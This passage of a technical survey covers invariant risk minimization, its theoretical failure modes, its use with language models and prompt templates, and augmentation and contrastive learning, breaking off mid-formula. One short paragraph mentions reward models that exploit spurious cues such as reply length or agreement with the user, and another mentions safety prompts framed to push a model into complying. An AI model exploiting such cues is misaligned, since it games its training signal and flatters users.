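Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what happens with more spurious features. In their model, each answer is +1 or −1, and the features scatter randomly around averages that depend on the answer. These averages are the same in every environment for the invariant features but vary between environments for the d spurious features.

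Two spurious features, A and B, are enough to show the problem. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 around these averages when the answer is +1, with the signs reversed when it is −1:

| Environment | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Possible third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

A and B are each related to the answer differently in the two training environments, but their sum, A + B, is related to it in exactly the same way in both. This is a spurious invariance, a pattern that holds across all the training environments but breaks outside them. Predicting from the sum alone gives the right answer about 98% of the time in training and about 2% of the time in the test. Training on the third environment as well would have exposed this, because the best classifier on A + B is different there.

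Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the features combine linearly. If there are d or fewer training environments, and their averages are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some combination that includes spurious features satisfies the IRM condition. This combination also has a lower training error than the invariant features alone because it contains more information, so IRM selects it. In some cases, a predictor that uses only spurious features outperforms the invariant one. With more than d environments, only the invariant features satisfy the condition, apart from degenerate cases. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear problems also requires more environments as the problem grows, although two were often enough in their experiments.

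For nonlinear models, extra environments may not help even in this way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. They define "near" by drawing a ball around each cluster of training examples in the space of spurious features. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, balls of radius 14.1 leave out fewer than four training examples in a million, so the penalty is almost zero. In a test environment whose clusters lie well outside the balls, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If that environment also reverses the links between spurious features and answers strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time.

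The theorem establishes that such a predictor exists and is nearly optimal under the training objective. It does not show that training would find it, and the construction needs environments that hardly overlap. But it means a low IRMv1 loss cannot guarantee good behaviour far from the training environments. The guarantee holds if the training environments cover the likely test conditions, but then ordinary training should work about as well.

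### Errors that cancel inside the penalty

IRMv1 can also fail with one spurious feature and any number of environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit's class and the colour, which each predict a label of +1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table compares ordinary training, the original bilevel form of IRM, and the linear form, which is IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight. Each predictor's output takes its sign from the digit, and the colour affects only the output's size.

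| Method | Output size, colour agrees with digit | Output size, colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original form | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear form | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Adding more training environments in which colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time does not change its solution.

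True invariance requires each output to correspond to the same average answer in both environments. When the linear form outputs 0.96, the average answer is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second, so the output is too high. When it outputs 0.29, the average answer is 0.38 in the first and 0.50 in the second, so the output is too low. The derivative in IRMv1 adds these errors, each weighted by its frequency and by the size of the output, and the total is zero in both environments. A single multiplier w cannot raise one output while lowering another, so the derivative with respect to w does not detect errors that cancel.

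The practical harm was smaller than the table suggests. All three predictors make the same yes/no decisions, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. When neural networks were trained on images with the same error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), trace the failure to the indirect way in which IRM compares environments. The original form requires the average answer for each output to equal a fixed function of that output, and the environments agree only because the function is the same for all of them. The linear form keeps only an average of this equation, and that average depends on the environment. Their alternative compares the environments directly by requiring the average output for each correct answer to be the same in all of them. In practice they impose a weaker condition, that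 the average of output times answer is equal across environments. If a and b are the output sizes when the colour agrees and disagrees with the digit, the condition for the two-bit problem is:

0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b

This holds only if a = b, so the predictor must ignore the colour. But the repair does not reduce the number of environments required. Huh and Baidya's guarantee for linear problems also requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

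Even the original form of IRM can select a predictor that does worse outside the training environments when several predictors are invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two inputs, each of which predicts the answer in the same way in every environment. A predictor based on the first input has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while one based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

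Random sampling can also make the linear form fail. If the digit is wrong exactly 25% of the time in three environments, and the colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the linear form finds the invariant predictor. If the digit's error rates are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for the colour, the linear form outputs zero for every input, because no useful predictor satisfies the condition exactly. Finite samples always contain such discrepancies. A moderate λ tolerates them, but no principled method for choosing λ was known when the analysis appeared in 2021.

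### Models that fit their training data

A large network can drive its training loss close to zero, and the penalty then becomes nearly useless. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low loss forces the penalty to be low as well. Let g be the derivative in IRMv1, and let L be the fastest rate at which it can change as w changes. Moving w in the direction that reduces the loss would then lower it by at least g²/(2L). Since the loss cannot fall below zero, it follows that:

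g² ≤ 2L R_e(φ)

With L = 1 and a loss of 0.01, for example, the squared derivative is at most 0.02, whatever features the model uses. A network that memorized every image in Colored MNIST, including those with flipped labels, would have almost no loss in either training environment. No other classifier could do noticeably better in either, so the network would pass the test for invariance without learning any invariant features.

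Experiments are consistent with this. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that when each environment had few examples, IRMv1 could bring its penalty close to zero without making invariant predictions. Their method drops the single multiplier and instead adjusts the whole model to one environment, then measures the adjusted model's loss in the others.

Yoshida and Slavakis keep the penalty but change how it combines examples and environments. IRMv1 averages the derivative over the examples in an environment and then squares it, so opposite errors can cancel. Their version prevents this by squaring each example's derivative before averaging. It also extrapolates beyond the training environments. If the penalties in two environments are 0.2 and 0.5, an ordinary weighted average lies between them, but weights of −1 and 2 give 0.8, which represents an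 imaginary environment more extreme than either. A second variant adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

They tested the first variant on artificial data in which two training environments became increasingly similar. They measured the average squared weight on the spurious inputs, which should be zero. As the environments converged, this rose from 0.21 to 0.46 and then 0.69 for IRMv1, compared with 0.13, 0.21 and 0.56 with extrapolation. Extrapolation therefore helped most when the environments were moderately different and much less when they were nearly the same. On Colored MNIST with a larger network, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, but on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches it scored slightly below ordinary training.

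The new penalty has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. When answers are noisy, it is above zero even for the correct invariant predictor, and so discourages it. It is also still zero for a model that fits every training example perfectly.

### Environments without labels

All these methods assume that someone has already sorted the data into environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, proposes to find the environments automatically. The procedure has three steps:

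1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Split the examples into the two groups between which the reference model's features are least invariant.
3. Run IRM or a similar method with those groups as environments.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the aim as finding environments that "maximally violate the invariant learning principle". On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mainly on colour. The most extreme split puts the images whose colour matches their label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, while shape does so for about 75% of both. IRM therefore discards colour.

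The procedure depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. In a follow-up experiment, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel confirmed that the inferred environments were useful only when the reference model focused on that feature. If the model had learned the right feature instead, the split would make the right feature look unstable.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this difficulty from inputs and answers alone. Suppose that in the pooled data the digit's class matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two different processes could have produced these data:

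| Process | Digit matches label | Colour matches label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% | Digit |
| Reversed version | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | Colour |

If the two environments are the same size, the pooled data from the two processes are statistically identical. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore treat both processes the same way and will choose the wrong feature for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to a broad class of processes. For any process in this class, another process with different invariant features could have produced the same pooled distribution.

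They also built the reversed dataset and trained models on both versions. The link between the spurious feature and the label was reversed in each test environment.

| Method | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| IRM with inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Environment inference matched the true environments on Colored MNIST but failed badly on the reversed version. It succeeded on the first dataset because the method relies on the assumption that a model learns the spurious feature first, which happened to be true there.

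Additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, can replace environment labels. Lin and colleagues train a function that uses this information to divide the examples into environments. They prove that, within their framework, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this to work. First, once the invariant features are known, the additional information must not help predict the answer any further. Second, for every spurious feature, the information must allow some division in which the feature's link to the answer differs between environments. If a spurious feature's link to the answer is the same across environments in every possible division, the method will keep that feature.

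Their test on photographs of celebrities shows how much the choice of information matters. The task was to detect smiles, which were linked to gender in the training data. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% both with ordinary training and when the method could use one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender itself reached 75.0%.

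Choosing environments remains partly a matter of judgement. Two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments because they follow the same distribution, but splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the link that should stay constant. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes the philosopher Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for this choice. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, now accepts that there was limited evidence that IRM outperformed ordinary training. One reason, Lopez-Paz argues, is that a single label provides only a few bits of information, which leaves too many possible solutions. Lopez-Paz still defends invariance as a guide to truth, and sketches how one might test a language model's statements for invariance when the model is in use instead of during training.

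### Predictions for prompts

With each template as an environment, IRM would encourage dependence on the template in the invented dataset of exam and chat prompts. Because of the label shift, when a model that is right 80% of the time answers "yes", it is correct on 90% of the exam prompts but only 73% of the chat prompts. A model that uses the template can output those probabilities, so its estimates are correct in each environment and its penalty is zero. A model that ignores the template must output the same probability in both, which is too low in one and too high in the other, so its penalty is positive. Domain-adversarial training on the same data would discourage dependence on the template. That dependence would do harm on a new template, where the share of "yes" answers could be anything.

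If every question appears in every template, the template alone does not help predict the answer, so the IRM penalty has little to remove. The penalty also does not measure whether the model's answer to a question changes with the template, which is the inconsistency that matters most to users. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in each of two templates but gets different questions wrong. Its "yes" and "no" answers could be equally reliable in both templates, which would make the penalty zero even though many answers change. This can happen because IRM compares groups of prompts, not two versions of the same question. On such data, IRM might correct a model that is overconfident in one template, but it does not directly encourage the answers to agree.

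Spurious invariance should be common in prompts. If every training template ends with the word "Answer:", a model can come to rely on that word, and comparing the templates will not reveal it. The comparison will also miss cues in the questions themselves. If the longest option is correct for 60% of the training questions, it is correct for 60% of them in every template, because the templates all use the same questions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, notes that IRM instead assumes that spurious links vary across the training environments.

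The number of environments is a further obstacle. Prompts differ in their headings, separators, option labels, capitalization, line breaks and order of parts. Most of these are fixed within a single template, so they can predict answers only in environments that mix layouts, such as collections of prompts from different websites. If 20 such features are linked to the answers, the linear theory requires more than 20 collections in which the links differ. With only a few templates or sources, many combinations of layout features could look invariant. Language models are nonlinear, and for nonlinear models the theory gives no guarantee on templates unlike any in the training set.

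A language model that fits its training answers almost perfectly would have a small IRM penalty whether or not it was robust, so the small penalty would not be evidence of robustness. The developer also usually knows in advance that the layout of a prompt template should not change the answer, and IRM does not use this information. Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, and contrast it with augmentation, which imposes known ones. IRM is more useful when nobody knows which features are spurious, provided that the available environments differ in the right ways.

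## Applying invariant risk minimization to language models

The original IRM experiments used small models that output a single number or label. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words. Its developers can treat websites, languages, prompt templates or personas as environments. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2022) adapted IRM to language models by replacing the IRMv1 penalty with an alternative that treats training as a game between environments.

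### The game version

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each environment e its own classifier w_e on top of a shared representation φ. Every prediction uses the average of all n classifiers:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ w_e(φ(x))

Training cycles through the environments. At each step, it adjusts only the current environment's classifier to reduce the loss of the averaged prediction on that environment's data. Training is at an equilibrium when no such adjustment would reduce that loss.

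Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged classifiers at equilibrium are exactly those that satisfy the IRM condition, provided that sums and multiples of the available classifiers are also available, as they are for linear classifiers. Suppose some classifier v has a lower loss in environment e than the current average of the n classifiers. Setting w_e to nv minus the sum of the other classifiers would make the average equal to v and lower the loss in e, so the current classifiers are not at equilibrium.

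Suppose there are two environments and a feature with one possible value, to which the classifiers assign scores w₁ and w₂. If the best score is 2 in both environments and both classifiers start at 0, the first turn sets w₁ to 4. The average is then 2, so the second turn changes nothing. If the best score is instead 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, w₁ becomes 6, w₂ becomes −4, w₁ becomes 10, w₂ becomes −8, and so on. The average alternates between 3 and 1 forever because no single score is best in both environments.

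Real training can oscillate in a similar way. On coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it relied on colour much less. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training at a low point in accuracy, using a threshold they chose by inspecting the accuracy curve. Stopping there works only if the extra training accuracy comes from a spurious feature.

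On Colored MNIST, the game reached a test accuracy of 59.9% with a fixed representation and 49.1% when it also trained φ, compared with 62.8% for IRMv1. On the clothing pictures, the version that trained φ did best, reaching 70.2% compared with 55.3% for IRMv1. The game's results also varied less between runs. But its equilibria satisfy the same condition as IRM, so it does not solve the problem of spurious invariance when there are too few environments.

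### One body and several heads

Peyrard and colleagues used DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small pretrained models that learn by predicting words hidden from a text. The main body of the model serves as φ. The classifiers are output heads, final layers that give a score to every word in the vocabulary. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of text from environment e and hide some of the words.
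2. Compute the features with φ and the word scores with every head.
3. Average the scores, convert them into probabilities and calculate the loss on the hidden words.
4. Adjust φ and the head for environment e, leaving the other heads unchanged.
5. Repeat with the next environment.

Ahuja and colleagues update φ only periodically, using the losses from all environments. Peyrard and colleagues found training more stable when they updated φ along with every head. The equivalence theorem describes equilibria but does not show that this schedule reaches one.

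They compared the game with three alternatives: ordinary training on the pooled text, giving each environment a separate head that made predictions alone, and averaging the heads as the game does but updating all of them on every batch. The last comparison shows whether updating the heads in turn makes a difference.

### Noise, gender and unfamiliar sources

The first experiment tested whether the game could train a model to ignore structured noise. One environment contained 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles, and the other contained 60,000 different articles with their HTML code. The test used clean sentences. Scores are perplexities, which are lower when a model predicts the hidden words better.

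| Model | Ordinary training | Separate heads | Averaged heads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.66 | 4.43 |
| RoBERTa | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.79 | 3.66 |

The game gave both models their lowest perplexity, but most of the improvement came from the additional training, since the original models scored 14.43 and 6.71. Because clean Wikipedia text was also one of the training environments, the test shows that the game limited the harm from noisy data, not that it improved performance in unseen conditions.

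The second experiment targeted a known spurious link between gendered words and their contexts. One environment kept the original text, and the other had gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". Peyrard and colleagues hid gendered words in test sentences and measured how unevenly the model divided its probability between the two words of a pair. If p is the female word's share, the bias score is 1 − H(p), where H is the entropy in bits. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 when one word gets all the probability. The columns show the size of the swapped environment relative to the original one.

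| Model and training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ordinary | 0.372 | 0.358 | 0.326 | 0.308 |
| DistilBERT, averaged heads | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.324 | 0.315 |
| DistilBERT, game | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.318 | 0.309 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0.273 | 0.259 |
| RoBERTa, averaged heads | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| RoBERTa, game | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.271 | 0.267 |

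Ordinary training performed best with equal amounts of original and swapped text, while the game did about as well with a quarter as much swapped text and did not raise perplexity. For RoBERTa, however, averaged heads without turns gave almost the same result at 25%. Substantial bias also remained, since a score of 0.31 corresponds to a split of more than four to one. Some of this bias may come from short runs, because the averages include models trained for only ten steps.

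When the sizes were equal, the game did no better than ordinary training. The same should hold for prompts if every question appears in every template, because the template then does not predict the answer.

In the third experiment, Peyrard and colleagues used naturally occurring environments. They trained on 11 sources from the Pile, a large text collection, including patents, Wikipedia and YouTube subtitles, and tested on others, such as emails and computer code. For DistilBERT, perplexity on the unfamiliar sources was 31.5 with ordinary training, 32.8 with averaged heads and 30.3 with the game. On new text from the training sources, the game lowered perplexity from 26.0 to 20.3. If the benefit came only from discarding source-specific patterns, the gain should not be larger on familiar sources, so some of the benefit probably has another cause. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding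 tasks, the average score rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

Another test used English and Farsi Wikipedia as the two environments. Training with the game lowered a multilingual model's perplexity from 14.56 to 6.44, but Peyrard and colleagues did not compare this with ordinary training. They suggest that φ may have learned to recognize the languages and treat them separately. A model trained on several prompt templates could do the same, reaching a low training loss on every template without learning anything that carries over to a new one.

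### A test on natural language inference

Peyrard and colleagues mainly measured word prediction. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Datasets for this task contain well-known spurious features. For example, hypotheses with words like "not" more often contradict their premises, so a model can do fairly well without using the premise.

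In a toy version with one-letter sentences, the results matched the theory. Ordinary training scored 85% on the training data and 0% when the spurious link reversed, while IRMv1 scored 75% on the training data and 100% after the reversal.

Dranker and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a collection of real sentence pairs. In one experiment they added an artificial marker to each hypothesis. The marker matched the correct label for 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. In another experiment they used the wording of the hypotheses themselves, training a separate model that received only the hypothesis and sorting the examples by whether its confident guesses were right or wrong. They mixed these groups in different proportions to create two environments, so that the wording predicted the label better in one than in the other.

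| Test examples | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial marker right 80% of the time | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| Artificial marker right 33% of the time | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Artificial marker always wrong | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Wording points to the right answer | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| Wording gives little indication | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Wording points to the wrong answer | 62.6% | 65.1% |

IRMv1 did better than ordinary training when the spurious feature was misleading and worse when it was helpful or absent. It did not stop the model relying on the marker, since a model trained without markers scored about 89% in the third row. The gains were small partly because ordinary training left less to correct than in the toy example. On real sentences, the content predicts the label correctly about 90% of the time and the marker only 80%, so ordinary training also favours the content. In Colored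 MNIST, label noise makes the spurious feature the better predictor.

A second natural feature, the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis, gave a similar but less certain result. When overlap was misleading, the F1 score rose from 62.7 to 64.1 with IRMv1, but the standard deviation across runs was 3.9. On two separate benchmarks built to expose reliance on such features, IRMv1 did no better than ordinary training on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues conclude that IRMv1's benefit does not extend to spurious features unlike those that distinguish its environments.

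They identify three conditions that favour IRMv1: the spurious feature appears in most examples, it is strongly linked to the answer, and the training set is large. With less data, ordinary training did better on both natural features. Some IRMv1 runs also collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A constant representation satisfies the penalty, and the prediction loss did not always prevent this solution.

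The gains in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* were much larger. That study kept DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. It covered three classification tasks and three ways for a spurious feature to arise: from the label, a hidden common cause, or selective sampling. When the spurious link reversed at test time, IRMv1 was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ordinary training across all nine combinations. Under the training conditions, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate.

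Freezing DistilBERT makes the problem linear and limits the classifier's ability to memorize examples, which avoids some of the failures described in the previous section. Several of the tests also added label noise, which makes ordinary training more likely to rely on spurious features. The results therefore don't show whether IRMv1 would help as much if the whole model were trained.

One experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, much like adding a misleading hint to a prompt. Morgan Freeman's name was linked to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

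| Test review | Ordinary training | IRMv1, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name disagrees with the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRMv1 greatly reduced the effect of the name but lost about four points of accuracy on unaltered reviews. A penalty weight of 10 gave slightly higher accuracy over all three conditions than ordinary training (74.5% against 73.9%), but left much more of the dependence on the name.

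### Prompt contexts as environments

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to a modern generative model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Each environment is a way of presenting the same task. For instance, a safety task might appear as a multiple-choice question or as an open request framed to make the model comply. Programs can mark the multiple-choice version reliably, but the open version needs another language model as judge, whose scores are less reliable.

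A simple way to encourage invariance is V-REx, which penalizes differences in average loss between environments:

(average of the losses) + λ (variance of the losses)

This can make the model worse. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice prompts and 0.5 on open ones. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04. Raising the first loss to 0.5 would increase the average to 0.5 but reduce the variance to zero, which would lower the total whenever λ is greater than 5. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the reliably marked prompts as anchors. Their penalty is the squared gap between the open and anchor losses, with the anchor loss held constant during each update, so the penalty itself never rewards worse performance on the anchors.

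All the methods used the same groups of training prompts and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled replies to each prompt. The table shows how often a model succeeded on every version of a task, for new prompts written by different models and procedures.

| Task | GRPO alone | With variance penalty | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
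| Moral reasoning | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The variance penalty hurt performance on safety and moral reasoning, where marking reliability differs most between versions. Anchors helped greatly on both. They helped less consistently on mathematics. With GSPO, a similar training method, anchors lowered the score on new prompts from 54.9% to 51.3%.

These gains are not direct evidence for IRM, because neither penalty requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. The anchor method also calculates the gap separately for each underlying task, so it uses the pairing between prompts that IRM ignores. It requires only similar rewards, not identical answers.

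Few other published studies appear to treat prompt contexts as environments during fine-tuning. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) creates environments from logically equivalent problems because ordinary reasoning datasets are not grouped this way. According to the paper, earlier invariance methods were designed mainly for classification, and none had been adapted to text generation with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses IRM to interpret training on faulty reasoning, treating each type of error as an environment.

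*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers vary less across personas than models trained on example responses. This comparison does not test the effect of an invariance penalty. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a causal regularization term for reward models, which score replies during the training of a language model. The term is meant to reduce reliance on spurious features such as a reply's length or its agreement with the user.

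### Looking for invariance when the model answers

Lopez-Paz proposes to move the search for invariance from training to use. The environments are contexts in which someone might ask a question, such as a persona, an academic discipline, a framing or a language. For this analogy Lopez-Paz cites *Context is Environment* (2024), by Gupta and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. Receive a question.
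2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer, and turn its suggestions into contexts.
3. Have the model answer the question in each context, with written reasoning if possible.
4. Give the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the invariant answer.

For a list of symptoms, the contexts might be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The procedure varies the context and keeps only what the answers have in common, even if that part was unlikely in each context. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. This differs from taking a majority vote over repeated answers to one prompt, which leaves the context unchanged.

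Lopez-Paz expects written reasoning to help because a label gives little information about how a model reached it. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" may have recognized the bird or only the water behind it. A language model might write that it does not know the species but can see water, which exposes the spurious feature. When two answers disagree, the model can also look for the step where their reasoning diverges. In Lopez-Paz's notation, the reasoning adds φ(x) to the usual pair of input and output. But written reasoning differs from a model's internal features, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that it helps only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

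Lopez-Paz concedes other limits. Contexts generated by one model are not independent sources, so they can reveal the effect of a framing but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus. If the corpus consistently named the wrong city as a country's capital, every persona might repeat the error. Detecting this spurious invariance would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The quality of the answer is also limited by the contexts the model generates. With too many contexts, the common part may become too vague to be useful.

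In the medical example, keeping only what all three answers share would discard the correct diagnosis if only the rheumatologist's viewpoint led to it. The procedure also depends on the prompts in steps 2 and 4, and a prompt-sensitive model might give a different result if they were reworded. IRM uses correct answers to check whether a feature predicts equally well in each environment, whereas this procedure checks only whether the model's answers agree. The procedure is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it.

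### The argument from scale

The main counterargument Lopez-Paz considers is that larger training sets will make explicit invariance unnecessary. With enough data, a model would encounter every correlation in every environment and could learn which are reliable. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep arising, so models will always meet conditions that their training data did not cover.

Even complete coverage might not be enough, because ordinary training minimizes average error. If colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of all images and shape in only 75%, training on more images in the same proportions will still favour colour. Scale helps more if the additional data let the model identify the environment, or if larger models can extract more reliable features.

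Some evidence on prompt formats favours the argument from scale. In Brittlebench, padding the prompt harmed Claude Opus 4.5 far less than the small Llama 3.1 8B. But those models differ in much more than size, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in robustness came from scale.

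## Augmentation invariance in vision and where it fails

Augmentation aims at pairwise invariance. It requires no environments, but the developer must know in advance which changes t, such as cropping a picture or altering its colours, should not affect the answer.

### Two uses of an altered copy

The simpler use of augmentation is to train on each copy with the original's label, which can greatly improve accuracy. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports results for Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Compared with training without any measures against overfitting, augmentation alone raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95% and lowered training accuracy from 99.53% to 92.33%. Augmentation is also one reason that ordinary training does well on benchmarks that test unfamiliar domains.

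The other use is to compare the copies directly. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method known as UDA. The model predicts probabilities for an unlabelled input x and for its copy t(x), and a consistency loss penalizes the difference. Each update holds the prediction for x fixed and moves the prediction for t(x) towards it. The total loss is the ordinary loss on labelled examples plus λ times the consistency loss, with λ usually set to 1.

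UDA helps most when labels are scarce. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% with 10% of the labels, but only from 78.43% to 79.05% with all the labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images. The method also works on text. Xie and colleagues paraphrased film reviews by translating them into French and back. With 20 labelled reviews, the error rate was 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had used 25,000.

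Their explanation treats each example as a point and joins two points if the augmentation can turn one into the other. If the augmentation never changes the label, every connected group of points has a single label, and one labelled example settles the whole group. Suppose that group i contains a share Pᵢ of the data and that there are m labelled examples. The probability that a new example falls in a group without a label is then:

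Σ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^m

With 20 randomly chosen labelled examples, the chance that a given group contains none of them is 12% if there are 10 equal groups and 82% if there are 100. A more varied augmentation joins more points, so there are fewer groups and fewer labels are needed. The argument fails if the augmentation changes even a few labels, because a single join between a "cat" group and a "dog" group merges them.

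### Why the features do not become constant

A model that gives the same confident answer to every input is perfectly consistent. UDA prevents this by also training on labelled examples, most of which such a model would get wrong. Contrastive learning uses no labels and instead prevents it by pushing the features of different images apart.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. One training step goes as follows:

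1. Take N images and make two copies of each by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it.
2. Compute the representation φ(x) of each copy, then pass it through a small extra network g, the projection head, to get z = g(φ(x)).
3. For each copy i, treat the other copy of the same image, j, as its match and the remaining 2N − 2 copies as non-matches.
4. Adjust φ and g to lower the loss below, averaged over all matching pairs.

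loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], summing over every copy k except i

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

With two images, there are four copies. If all four have identical features, the fraction in brackets is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the two copies of each image have identical features, and these are at right angles to the other image's features, then with τ = 0.5 the fraction is e²/(e² + 2), or 0.79. The loss falls to 0.24, so constant features are a poor solution.

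After training, Chen and colleagues discarded g, froze φ and trained a linear classifier on φ's features. With a SimCLR network four times as wide as a standard ResNet-50, the classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels. At the standard width, it reached 69.3%.

The choice of augmentations strongly affects what a network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Recolouring the crops prevents this. Stronger recolouring raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

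### Noise unlike the training noise

Networks that learn to cope with one distortion often fail on another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

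Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight but scored only 11–14% on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to predict when robustness will carry over. They describe a change t by its average effect on a trained network's features:

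f(t) = average of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)] over a sample of images

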